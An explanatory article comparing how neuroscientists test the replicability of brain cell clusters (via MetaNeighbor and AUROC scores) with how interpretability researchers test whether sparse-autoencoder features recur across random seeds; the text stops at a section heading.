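# Replicability of brain cell taxonomies and sparse-autoencoder feature dictionaries across datasets and random seeds

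## Cell clusters, learned features and the kinds of repeat experiment

A brain cell taxonomy is a catalogue of the kinds of cell in a brain. Neuroscientists build one by measuring which genes are active in each of many cells and using an algorithm to group cells with similar gene activity. A feature dictionary is a catalogue of patterns inside an artificial neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work internally, build one by training a second, smaller network on the internal signals of the first. Neither algorithm starts from a list of right answers, and both produce thousands of units (cell types or features), or millions in the largest feature dictionaries. Researchers in both fields have therefore had to ask whether a second attempt would find the same units.

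### Sorting cells by gene expression

Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them at any time. To use a gene, the cell copies it into RNA, so a cell's RNA shows which genes it is using. In single-cell RNA sequencing, researchers take a piece of tissue, separate its cells with an enzyme, and load them into a device that tags the RNA of each cell with its own short barcode. A sequencing machine reads the RNA from all the cells together, and software uses the barcodes to count each gene's RNA molecules in each cell.

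Single-nucleus RNA sequencing follows the same plan but uses only the cell nuclei. It works on frozen, archived tissue, which is a large practical advantage, but it detects fewer genes. *Single-nucleus and single-cell transcriptomes compared in matched cortical cell types* (Bakken, Hodge and colleagues, 2018) reports about 11,000 genes detected in a whole cell from mouse visual cortex and about 7,000 in a nucleus. The mix of RNA also differs. *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that RNA from the gene *Malat1* accumulates in nuclei, while RNA from *Ywhaz* is scarce there. The two methods therefore measure somewhat different RNA profiles for the same kind of cell.

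Either way, the result is a table of counts with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Analysts then follow a fairly standard series of steps, described in the tutorial *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019). They first discard cells with too little RNA. They then divide each count by the cell's total, multiply by a constant and take the logarithm, so that a cell does not stand out merely because more of its RNA was sequenced. Next they keep only the highly variable genes because, as the guide *Establishing single cell RNA transcriptomics* explains, much of the table hardly varies between cells and doesn't help distinguish them. Finally, principal component analysis, which combines many correlated columns into a few, reduces the remaining genes to perhaps 50 numbers per cell.

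In the last step, clustering, the software links each cell to its nearest neighbours in this reduced space. An algorithm, commonly Leiden, then searches the resulting network for groups of cells with many links to each other and few to cells outside the group. Each group is a cell cluster, a candidate for a cell type. The number of clusters depends on both the data and a resolution parameter that the analyst sets. According to the description of the analysis tool *scExplorer*, this parameter controls whether the output is a few broad populations or many fine ones.

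Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, did this for the whole adult mouse brain. They sequenced about 7 million cells from 317 mice and discarded those that looked damaged or stuck together, which left about 4.0 million. The losses were probably greatest among large, fragile neurons, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. Their software split the cells into groups and then split each group again. It kept two clusters separate only if at least eight genes differed sharply between them. To count, a gene had to be active in at least 40 or 50 per cent of the cells in one cluster, depending on the version of the sequencing kit. The share of cells in which it was active had to be more than 70 per cent lower in the other cluster, and its average level had to differ more than twofold. A stricter rule would have produced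 fewer clusters.

The final count was 5,322 clusters. Yao and colleagues grouped the clusters by their transcription factors, the genes whose products switch other genes on and off, into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. The result is a cell taxonomy, a set of clusters in nested levels from broad to fine. French, Suresh and Gillis (2025) report in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* that the smallest cluster holds 9 cells and the largest 264,669, and that the ten largest hold 28.9 per cent of all the cells.

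Yao and colleagues warned that some of their clusters may not be true cell types and that their scheme might need revision. The Allen Institute's *whole mouse brain consensus* (2025) revised it by pooling their cells with a separate Broad Institute atlas of 4.4 million nuclei and reclustering the combined data, which produced 43 classes, 414 subclasses, 1,386 supertypes and 6,721 clusters.

### Splitting activations into features

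A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and uses it to compute the next layer's list. A single position in the list is often called a neuron, by loose analogy with the brain.

Trying to understand a model by finding out what each neuron responds to works badly, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in miniature networks. On this account, a model represents more things than it has neurons by using a different direction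 for each, which is a particular blend of many neurons. The directions overlap, but only a few of these things appear in any one stretch of text, so the model can usually separate them.

If that is right, an activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions drawn from a long list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn the list. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, it has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

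$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The vector $z$ has one entry for each feature, and there are normally far more features than neurons. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$, and the more $x$ points in that direction, the larger $z_i$ becomes. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, which leaves the feature off. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction, which the SAE adds in proportion to $z_i$ when it builds $\hat{x}$, its reconstruction of $x$. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. A feature, which many papers call a latent, is one entry of $z$ together with its two directions, and the set of all features is the SAE's dictionary.

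Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of $z$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks, and it pushes the SAE to activate few features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with no such penalty could copy its input well without separating anything.

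Researchers would rather penalise the number of active features, but they use L1 because that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. L1 has two known faults. The first is that an SAE could halve every entry of $z$ and double every decoder direction, which would leave the copy unchanged and halve the penalty without making $z$ any sparser. Fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1 prevents this. The second fault is shrinkage, which means that the SAE underestimates the strength of every feature. For example, if an activation consists of a single feature at strength $a$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$ (or at zero, if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$).

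Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty altogether with a rule called TopK. The encoder computes a score for every feature, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The loss is then the squared error alone, and no penalty shrinks the surviving entries. The researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. But every activation gets the same number, whether the token is a comma or a key word in an argument. One later variant, BatchTopK, fixes the total across a batch of activations instead, and another, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that values of $k$ between 32 and 150 are common and that the L1 version is now mainly a baseline. The choice between L1 and TopK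 matters for replication because the two designs differ in how well their SAEs agree from one run to the next.

After training, people or other language models look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. Shu and colleagues mention a GPT-4 feature that responds to remarks about people having flaws. Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features on GPT-4.

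The main difference between the fields when comparing two inventories is that a cell belongs to exactly one cluster at any given level of a taxonomy, whereas an SAE represents an activation as a sum of several features. If a second clustering run draws the boundaries differently, some cells move to a different cluster. If a second SAE run learns a different direction for one feature, the features active alongside it must compensate, or the reconstruction gets worse. An SAE's designer also fixes the dictionary size before training, while the number of clusters results from the resolution setting or from a stopping rule like the one about eight genes.

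The numbering of cell clusters and SAE features is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling an SAE's features doesn't change what it does, so feature 12 in one run has no special relation to feature 12 in another. Every comparison therefore needs a way to match clusters or features. For cell clusters, a common choice is MetaNeighbor, which tests whether clusters from one dataset pick out matching cells in another. For features, it is usually cosine similarity, which measures how closely two features' directions align.

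### What a repeat experiment changes

Getting the same result when repeating an experiment can mean very different things, depending on what the two attempts had in common.

| What changes | With cell clusters | With feature dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The same table of counts and the same software, with new random numbers | The same activations in the same order, with new starting weights |
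| Sample of data | Other cells, handled in the same way | Other text, run through the same model |
| Laboratory and technology | Another team, another sequencing method, or nuclei in place of cells | No close counterpart |
| Analysis pipeline | Another clustering package or other settings | Another SAE design or dictionary size |
| Species or model | For example, mouse and human | Another language model |

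The random seed is the number that fixes every random choice in a computation. An SAE begins from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose isolated the effect of those weights by training two SAEs on the same data in the same order. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues did much the same in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of the language model GPT-2. Other seed experiments vary more than the starting weights. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also selected the data for training and evaluation, so comparing two seeds belongs partly in the table's second row. Clustering has random steps too. Leiden visits cells in random order, and the whole-brain atlas software picked its variable genes from a random subset of cells.

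Comparisons between laboratories nearly always involve several differences at once. French and colleagues compared the 2023 whole-brain atlas with the Broad Institute's. Different teams built the two atlases from different mice, one using whole cells and the other nuclei, and each team clustered its data in its own way. A cluster found in both atlases has been reproduced despite all these differences, but when a cluster appears in only one, the comparison alone cannot show which difference is responsible. The 2021 motor cortex atlas makes it somewhat easier to separate such effects, because Yao, Liu and colleagues had seven RNA datasets from several sequencing methods and also compared three analysis packages.

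The last row of the table contains the most demanding kind of repeat experiment. *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass* compares neuron types across species, and *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares dictionaries from different language models. Disagreement at this level may reflect real differences between the brains or models rather than an error. The parallel between brains and models is also loose. Another language model, with its own design and training text, is more like another species than another mouse. The closest equivalent to a second mouse would be the same model retrained from new starting weights.

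The table leaves out some checks that resemble repeat experiments. Yao and colleagues cross-validated their whole-brain clusters by training a classifier on four-fifths of the cells and testing whether it assigned the rest to their original clusters. The median accuracy was 0.87 for clusters and 0.98 for subclasses. This is good evidence that the clusters can be told apart, but because the test used existing clusters, it doesn't show whether clustering the cells again would produce the same boundaries.

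Rerun stability is agreement between runs on the same data that differ only in the random seed, while replicability is agreement between results from separately collected data. Neither guarantees the other. An algorithm with no random steps has perfect rerun stability even on pure noise, because it divides the data in the same arbitrary way every time, but those divisions would not recur in a new sample. Low rerun stability is still a warning about replicability, because results that vary on identical data are unlikely to agree better on new data.

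Published work on cell clusters mostly tests replicability, while published work on SAEs mostly tests rerun stability. Practical circumstances partly explain the difference. Sequencing destroys the cell, and every laboratory that studies the mouse brain starts with new animals, so ordinary research produces separately collected datasets. A language model can be run twice on the same text and produce the same activations, so the easiest repeat experiment is to retrain an SAE with a new seed. Collecting activations from different text would not be much harder, and it would bring SAE experiments closer to what neuroscientists mean by replication.

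## How MetaNeighbor decides that two cell clusters match

Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018) introduced MetaNeighbor in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*. It matches cell clusters with a prediction test instead of directly comparing their average RNA profiles, because differences between laboratories interfere with that comparison. When French and colleagues correlated the average profiles from the two whole-brain atlases, the profiles grouped by atlas. The prediction test assumes that if a cluster is a real cell type with its own pattern of gene activity, its cells in one dataset should help pick out the matching cells in another.

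### From gene counts to votes

MetaNeighbor takes each dataset's table of counts and the cluster label that the original researchers gave each cell, and does no clustering of its own.

The software first chooses genes. It sorts each dataset's genes into ten bins by how strongly the cells express them, drops the top bin, and takes the most variable quarter of the genes in each remaining bin. It then keeps only the genes selected in every dataset. This can leave very few genes when there are many datasets. In that case, Bioconductor's *MetaNeighbor*, the tutorial for the R version, suggests keeping any gene selected in more than half of the datasets. If few genes remain with only two or three datasets, the tutorial advises against using the method, because the datasets may contain different kinds of cell.

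Next, the software computes a Spearman correlation between every pair of cells. It ranks the chosen genes within each cell from least to most active and correlates the two sets of ranks. Two cells with the same gene ranking have a correlation of 1, even if the sequencing machine counted more RNA molecules in one than in the other. Taking logarithms of a cell's counts or rescaling them doesn't change the ranking, so the correlation stays the same.

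In the resulting network, every cell is linked to every other. The software ranks the links by strength and rescales the ranks to run from 0 to 1, so that a few extreme correlations cannot dominate the later calculations.

It then hides the cluster labels of one dataset, the test dataset, and leaves the others in place as training data. Each labelled cell now "votes" on each test cell, and the weight of its vote is the strength of the link between them. The score of test cell $i$ for cluster $c$ is

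$$s_i(c) = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between cells $i$ and $j$. The top line adds up the links to the labelled cells of cluster $c$. The bottom line, called the node degree, adds up the cell's links to everything in the network. Without this division, cells that resemble nearly all others would come out on top for every cluster. For example, suppose one test cell has links with a total weight of 150, of which 45 go to cluster $c$, and another has a total of 100, of which 40 go to $c$. The first has more votes, but its score is 0.3 and the second cell's is 0.4.

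Finally, the software ranks the test cells by score and checks whether the cells with the matching label are near the top. The code for this step, in *R/neighborVoting.R*, excludes the cells of all other datasets before the ranking, so each test cell is ranked only against cells from its own laboratory. The software repeats the procedure with each dataset as the test dataset and averages the results.

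Ranking cells within one dataset corrects for some differences between laboratories. Suppose the RNA in the test dataset is of poorer quality, so all its cells correlate more weakly with the training cells and every score drops by half. The cells keep the same order, so the result doesn't change. If the software ranked both laboratories' cells together, those from the weaker dataset would rank last whatever their type. But ranking within a dataset doesn't correct for differences that change the order. Nuclei lack some of the RNA found in whole cells, and the order can change if that loss makes some cell types harder to distinguish than others. A low score may then reflect the sequencing method, even if the cluster is real.

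### One-versus-all and one-versus-best scores

MetaNeighbor measures success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen cell from the target cluster scores higher than a randomly chosen cell from outside it. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5.

Take a test dataset of six cells. Two belong to the target cluster and have scores of 0.8 and 0.7. The other four have scores of 0.75, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes eight pairs of a target cell and another cell. The target cell at 0.8 wins all four of its pairs. The one at 0.7 wins three and loses to the cell at 0.75. The AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. Crow and colleagues calculate it directly from the ranks:

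$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_i R_i}{N\,N_{\text{neg}}} - \frac{N+1}{2\,N_{\text{neg}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of target cells, $N_{\text{neg}}$ the number of other cells, and $R_i$ the rank of target cell $i$, counted from the bottom. The target cells have ranks 6 and 4, which gives 10/8 − 3/8 = 7/8 again.

This is the one-versus-all score, and it depends heavily on which other cells are in the dataset. If the laboratory had also collected 96 cells of an unrelated kind, all with scores below 0.2, the target cells would score higher in 199 of 200 pairs. The AUROC would rise to 0.995, even though the target cluster would be no easier to tell apart from its closest neighbour.

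*Protocol 1*, a tutorial from the Gillis lab, which developed MetaNeighbor, shows the same effect in four datasets from the human pancreas. Of the 15,793 cells, 9,341 are endocrine cells, which make hormones. Any cluster of non-endocrine cells resembles other non-endocrine cells more than it resembles endocrine cells, so even two unrelated non-endocrine clusters get an AUROC of roughly 0.6 or more. One remedy is to compare only related cells. When the Gillis lab repeated the analysis on endocrine cells alone, with newly chosen genes, the five main endocrine types still matched their counterparts almost perfectly, while the score between two different types, alpha and beta cells, fell from high to low. *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* (2021) similarly separates inhibitory from excitatory neurons before choosing genes.

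The one-versus-best score makes the test harder without any sorting by hand. For each training cluster, the software finds the two clusters in the test dataset that match it most closely and scores the closest against the second closest. Suppose the cells at 0.75 and 0.4 in the example form the second-closest cluster. Only four pairs remain, the target cell scores higher in three of them, and the AUROC falls to 3/4. Adding unrelated cells would not change this score. In the whole-brain atlases, French and colleagues found one-versus-all scores above 0.95 for almost every cluster, but one-versus-best scores averaged only about 0.6.

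### Choosing which pairs count as matches

A high score in one direction is not enough to pair two clusters, because a cluster with no counterpart still has a closest match. Two of the four pancreas datasets lack a cluster of mast cells, a type of immune cell. In those datasets, the closest match for mast cells from the other datasets was connective-tissue cells. When the Gillis lab swapped the roles of the datasets, mast cells were not the closest match for the connective-tissue cells.

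Two clusters are a reciprocal best match when each is the other's closest counterpart. The AUROCs in the two directions usually differ because each uses a different dataset's cells for comparison. By default, the software reports the average of the two.

The Gillis lab treats two clusters as replicated if they are reciprocal best matches and score above 0.9 on the one-versus-all test, or above 0.7 on the stricter one-versus-best test. The lab describes both thresholds as rules of thumb from experience, and neither corresponds to a known error rate. *How many markers are needed to robustly determine a cell's type?* (2021) also uses 0.7 and requires it in both directions. The thresholds also depend on the choice of genes, and Bioconductor warns that 0.9 may not be suitable with fewer than about 200 genes. Some reciprocal matches will occur by chance, and according to Bioconductor, comparing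 brain with pancreas will probably produce some.

The pancreas results include good and bad matches. A cluster that one research team had left "unclassified" was a reciprocal best match for another team's Schwann cells, which support nerve fibres, with a score of 0.99. This was a useful discovery that nobody could have made from the labels. But the results also include a reciprocal match, at 0.91, between two groups labelled "nan", a code for a missing value. Neither team had assigned those cells a type. The pair passes the 0.9 rule, but the one-versus-best analysis left both groups out.

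With more than two datasets, the software joins reciprocal matches into larger groups called meta-clusters. According to the package manual, *Single cell replicability analysis* by Crow, Ballouz and colleagues, if cluster 1 matches both cluster 2 and cluster 3, all three go into one meta-cluster even if 2 and 3 do not match each other. In the pancreas, this produced 12 meta-clusters, seven of which had members in all four datasets, and left eight clusters unmatched. The Gillis lab notes that unmatched clusters usually contain damaged cells, contamination, or pairs of cells that the device read as one.

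The full network becomes impractical for large atlases. For the 8.3 million cells that French and colleagues compared, it would have about 69 trillion entries. A faster version of the software skips the step that ranks the links. A whole cluster's votes then depend only on the sum of its cells' standardised profiles, so the software can use one summed profile per cluster instead of comparing every pair of cells. In Bioconductor's timings, a job with 10,000 cells took about an hour with the original version and ten seconds with the fast one, though on different computers. The two versions give slightly different scores.

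Researchers can also save the summed profiles for reuse. In a second tutorial, the Gillis lab scores an older set of mouse cells against stored profiles from a large reference atlas. This is convenient for labelling new data, but the votes go only from the reference to the new cells, so the comparison cannot produce a reciprocal best match.

MetaNeighbor is still in use. For example, *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass* applies both kinds of score using the 1,000 most variable genes. However, Bioconductor has deprecated the MetaNeighbor package and announced that it will be removed from version 3.24. The Gillis lab also provides the code on GitHub, including a Python version.

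### Tests on known and simulated cell types

Crow and colleagues first tested MetaNeighbor on the undisputed distinction between neurons and other brain cells, using eight datasets with a total of 13,928 cells. They used 106 sets of genes with related functions instead of the most variable genes, and random sets of the same sizes as a control. Every set, including the random ones, did better than chance, and the average AUROC was 0.80. The average was 0.69 for the harder distinction between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which they tested on 3,971 cells from four datasets.

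Random genes work, according to Crow and colleagues, because a cell's type affects the activity of so many genes that almost any large sample of them carries some information about it. Larger samples carry more. Random sets of 100 genes averaged 0.75 on the neuron test and sets of 800 averaged 0.87 (a figure legend in the paper gives slightly higher values, 0.80 and 0.90). This is encouraging for the method because the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of genes. But it also means that a high AUROC between broad classes of cell is easy to get and reveals little about which genes make a type what it is.

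Choosing variable genes worked much better, and with the standard selection the AUROC for excitatory against inhibitory neurons rose to 0.99. When Crow and colleagues sorted genes by how much they varied relative to their average level, sets of more variable genes generally scored higher, but the most variable one per cent scored only 0.47, no better than guessing.

Researchers are mostly interested in types that are rarer or harder to distinguish than these. Crow and colleagues simulated such types by altering data from three of the studies. To make a type rare, they discarded excitatory neurons until these made up 20 per cent or 1 per cent of the cells. To make it harder to distinguish, they replaced a chosen share of each excitatory neuron's gene values with values from an inhibitory neuron they had set aside. When they replaced 90 per cent of the values, only a tenth of the genes still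 distinguished the two types. They repeated each combination of rarity and replacement share 100 times with different cells and genes.

The rarity of the target cell type made almost no difference, even when a test dataset contained only one such cell. This is roughly as expected, because the AUROC is an average over pairs and does not depend on the number of target cells. However, these figures are averages over 100 repeats, and a single result from a real study with one such cell could be far from the average. Subtlety mattered more, although the best functional gene set still reached an AUROC of 0.71 with nearly 90 per cent of the gene values overwritten. Above 99 per cent, it fell to chance.

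Crow and colleagues regard 90 per cent as an extreme degree of similarity. But excitatory and inhibitory neurons differ in many genes, so a tenth of that difference may still be larger than the difference between two neighbouring clusters in a fine taxonomy. The simulated cells also had correct labels, whereas in practice a clustering algorithm assigns the labels, and the question is whether to trust them.

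### Interneurons in three studies

The harder test involved interneurons, the inhibitory neurons of the cortex that mostly connect to other cells nearby. Zeisel and colleagues had clustered them into 16 subtypes in 2015, and Tasic and colleagues into 23 in 2016. Crow and colleagues added six groups from their own dataset, described in a companion paper by Paul and colleagues. The researchers had defined these six by using genetic labels, rather than clustering, to pick out cell populations whose shape and electrical behaviour were already well documented. Together, the three datasets contained 1,583 interneurons in 45 subtypes.

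Crow and colleagues scored every subtype against those in the other datasets. They counted two subtypes as a match if they were reciprocal best matches or if their AUROC was at least 0.95. Of the 45 subtypes, 24 fell into 11 replicated groups. Two of these groups had members in all three datasets, and the other nine had members in two. Groups with scores of 0.94 and 0.91 were included because a reciprocal best match was enough on its own.

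The overall figure hides a large difference between the datasets:

| Dataset | Basis for the subtypes | Subtypes | Subtypes in a replicated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues | Genetic labels for known populations | 6 | 6 |
| Tasic and colleagues | Clustering by gene expression | 23 | 11 |
| Zeisel and colleagues | Clustering by gene expression | 16 | 7 |

All six known populations had a counterpart. The two studies that relied on clustering shared only seven of the 11 groups, less than half of either study's list.

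A subtype may lack a match only because one study divided the cells more finely than another. Nearly all of Tasic's subtypes that express the gene *Pvalb*, as well as one of Zeisel's, scored above 0.9 against a single broad group in Paul's data. Crow and colleagues suggest that these subtypes may all belong to one larger type. The reciprocal-best-match rule can link only one of them to the broad group, so it leaves the rest unmatched even though their cells are similar.

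The exact pairings can also change even when the scores are high. Bioconductor's tutorial repeats the comparison between the Tasic and Zeisel interneurons, using a reduced table of about 3,000 genes. Only four of the seven pairings reappear as reciprocal best matches. For example, Tasic's subtype Sncg pairs with Zeisel's subtype Int5 in the tutorial, with a score of 0.96, but with Int6 in the 2018 paper, with a score of 0.95. When several neighbouring subtypes all score above 0.9, changing the list of genes can change which one ranks first.

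### Marker genes and data integration

Before MetaNeighbor, researchers usually compared clusters by their marker genes, the few genes that are much more active in one cluster than in the others. Tasic and colleagues had tried this with Zeisel's subtypes. A small number had a clear match, but others had several candidates or none. MetaNeighbor reproduced the clear matches without hand-picked genes and scored each one.

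Marker lists discard most of the data. Two laboratories can find the same cells and still put different genes at the top of their lists. French and colleagues tested the marker lists from the two whole-brain atlases and found only 30 pairs of clusters with significant overlap under their strictest correction. One of the 11 replicated interneuron groups, Ndnf Car4, had an AUROC of 0.95, but Crow and colleagues found no marker gene for it that met their standard, which included a more than fourfold difference in each dataset. Either its identity depends on many small differences that a short list would miss, or the match is weaker than its score suggests.

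Data integration is the other common approach. Integration software adjusts two datasets to remove the differences between them, so that analysts can cluster the cells together or transfer labels from one dataset to the other. Pooled data contain more cells and may reveal a type too rare for either laboratory to find alone, whereas MetaNeighbor can only test clusters that analysts have already defined.

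But integration is partly circular as a test of replicability. As Crow and colleagues point out, these methods assume that the datasets contain matching signals and then align the data to bring them out. If a type exists in only one dataset, the software may still move its cells towards cells in the other, and so create part of the resulting agreement. The adjustment can also go wrong in other ways. Melsted compares eight widely used methods in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses are often poorly calibrated*. MetaNeighbor leaves each laboratory's expression data unchanged, so it can show that a cluster has no counterpart.

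MetaNeighbor is still partly circular, because most of the clusters came from gene expression data and it then tests them on gene expression. Crow and colleagues therefore caution that their estimates "must be regarded as optimistic". Using a second dataset helps, since a cluster that arose from random noise in one laboratory should not match cells in another. It helps less when cells vary along a smooth gradient. If two laboratories' algorithms both happen to split the gradient near the middle, each half will match its counterpart with a high AUROC, even though there is no natural boundary there.

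Crow and colleagues therefore call for other kinds of evidence, and their study provides a little. It matches RNA-based clusters to Paul's six populations, whose shape and electrical behaviour are known, though the genetic labels used to select those cells also depend partly on marker genes. The analysis also predicted a new marker, *Ptn*, for the best-matched group, a rare kind of interneuron with unusually long connections. When the researchers labelled *Ptn*-expressing cells in mouse cortex, they found neurons with the expected long-range form that also contained Nos1, a protein already known to mark this type.

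## How two learned features are judged to be the same

MetaNeighbor compares two clusters through the cells in them. Researchers usually compare SAEs more simply, through their learned weights. This works because two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model share a coordinate system. Position 5 of an activation refers to the same coordinate in both, so it makes sense to measure the angle between a direction in one dictionary and a direction in the other.

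### Order and length are arbitrary

As Paulo and Belrose observed, reordering an SAE's features doesn't change its output, and a dictionary of $n$ features has $n!$ possible orders (3.6 million for ten features). Two runs could therefore learn the same features in a different order and look unrelated until someone matched them up.

The length of a direction can also be arbitrary, because an SAE with a plain ReLU can offset a shorter decoder direction with larger activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats two dictionaries as equivalent if reordering and rescaling the directions turns one into the other.

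Cosine similarity ignores length. For two directions $u$ and $v$, it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Each feature $i$ in dictionary $A$ has a decoder direction $d_i^A$ and an encoder direction $e_i^A$, so a pair of features has two cosines. The decoder cosine, $\cos(d_i^A, d_j^B)$, compares what the two features add to the reconstruction. The encoder cosine, $\cos(e_i^A, e_j^B)$, compares what they respond to. A feature's two directions are often identical at the start of training, but they can diverge as training continues.

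Song and colleagues use the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so two exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. This is questionable for SAEs because a feature's activation is never negative, which means a feature that adds a direction cannot replace one that subtracts it.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

The simplest way to match features is to find, for each feature in $A$, the feature in $B$ with the highest cosine. The average of these highest values is the mean maximum cosine:

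$$\mathrm{MMC}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(d_i^A, d_j^B)$$

Nothing prevents several features in $A$ from choosing the same neighbour. One-to-one matching rules this out by giving every feature in $A$ a different partner in $B$. If $\pi(i)$ is the partner of feature $i$, the best matching is the one with the highest average cosine:

$$\mathrm{score}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_i^A, d_{\pi(i)}^B\big)$$

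The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying every possibility. Song and colleagues use absolute values in their version of the score, which they call the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. Despite the name, it compares decoder directions and does not correlate activations.

Suppose two dictionaries have three features each, with these decoder cosines:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
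|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $a_3$ | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ have $b_1$ as their nearest neighbour, and $a_3$ has $b_3$. The mean maximum cosine is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.90)/3 = 0.90, and all three features in $A$ have a counterpart at a threshold of 0.7. But $b_2$ is not the nearest neighbour of any feature in $A$. The mean from $B$ to $A$ is only 0.72, because $b_2$ has a cosine of 0.30 with its nearest neighbour.

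The Hungarian algorithm pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$, for a total of 2.15. The next-best arrangement, which swaps the partners of $a_1$ and $a_2$, totals 1.95. Only two of the three pairs now reach 0.7. Nearest-neighbour matching finds a feature in $B$ close to $a_2$, but one-to-one matching shows that $B$ has no separate feature for it. The algorithm must also pair leftover features, however poor the fit, so its output means little without a threshold.

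Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder cosines and once on the encoder cosines, to get two matchings, $\pi_{\text{dec}}$ and $\pi_{\text{enc}}$. Features $i$ and $j$ count as shared only if

$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\text{enc}}(i) = j, \qquad \cos(d_i^A, d_j^B) \ge 0.7, \qquad \cos(e_i^A, e_j^B) \ge 0.7$$

In practice, two features rarely have the same nearest neighbour, as they do in the example. Gerasimov and colleagues matched their SAEs with both methods and found that 97.8 per cent of the features matched by either method were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose found that switching to nearest neighbours left their fraction of shared features essentially unchanged. Where the methods disagreed, the nearest neighbour was already matched to another feature.

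Running time is a reasonable basis for choosing between the Hungarian algorithm and nearest-neighbour matching. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of features, while that of nearest-neighbour matching grows only with the square. With the Hungarian algorithm, Song and colleagues needed a few hours to compare two dictionaries with 65,536 features.

Adding the encoder conditions can matter far more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 per cent of features had a neighbour with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7 per cent passed the strict rule. Both figures describe the same SAEs, so a percentage of "shared" features means little without the rule used to calculate it.

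### Reappearance over many seeds

A comparison of two runs gives a yes or a no for each feature, so it cannot distinguish a feature that every run finds from one that half of them find. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimate a reappearance probability. They choose one SAE as the anchor and count how many of the other $N$ contain a close neighbour of each of its features:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge \theta\Big\}$$

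Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor and $\theta$ is the threshold, normally 0.7. The term in braces is 1 if SAE number $k$ has a feature that meets this threshold and 0 otherwise. With 95 other SAEs, the standard error of $\hat{p}_i$ is at most about 0.05. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (at most four runs).

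This measure is more lenient than the strict rule because it ignores the encoder and allows several features to share a neighbour.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

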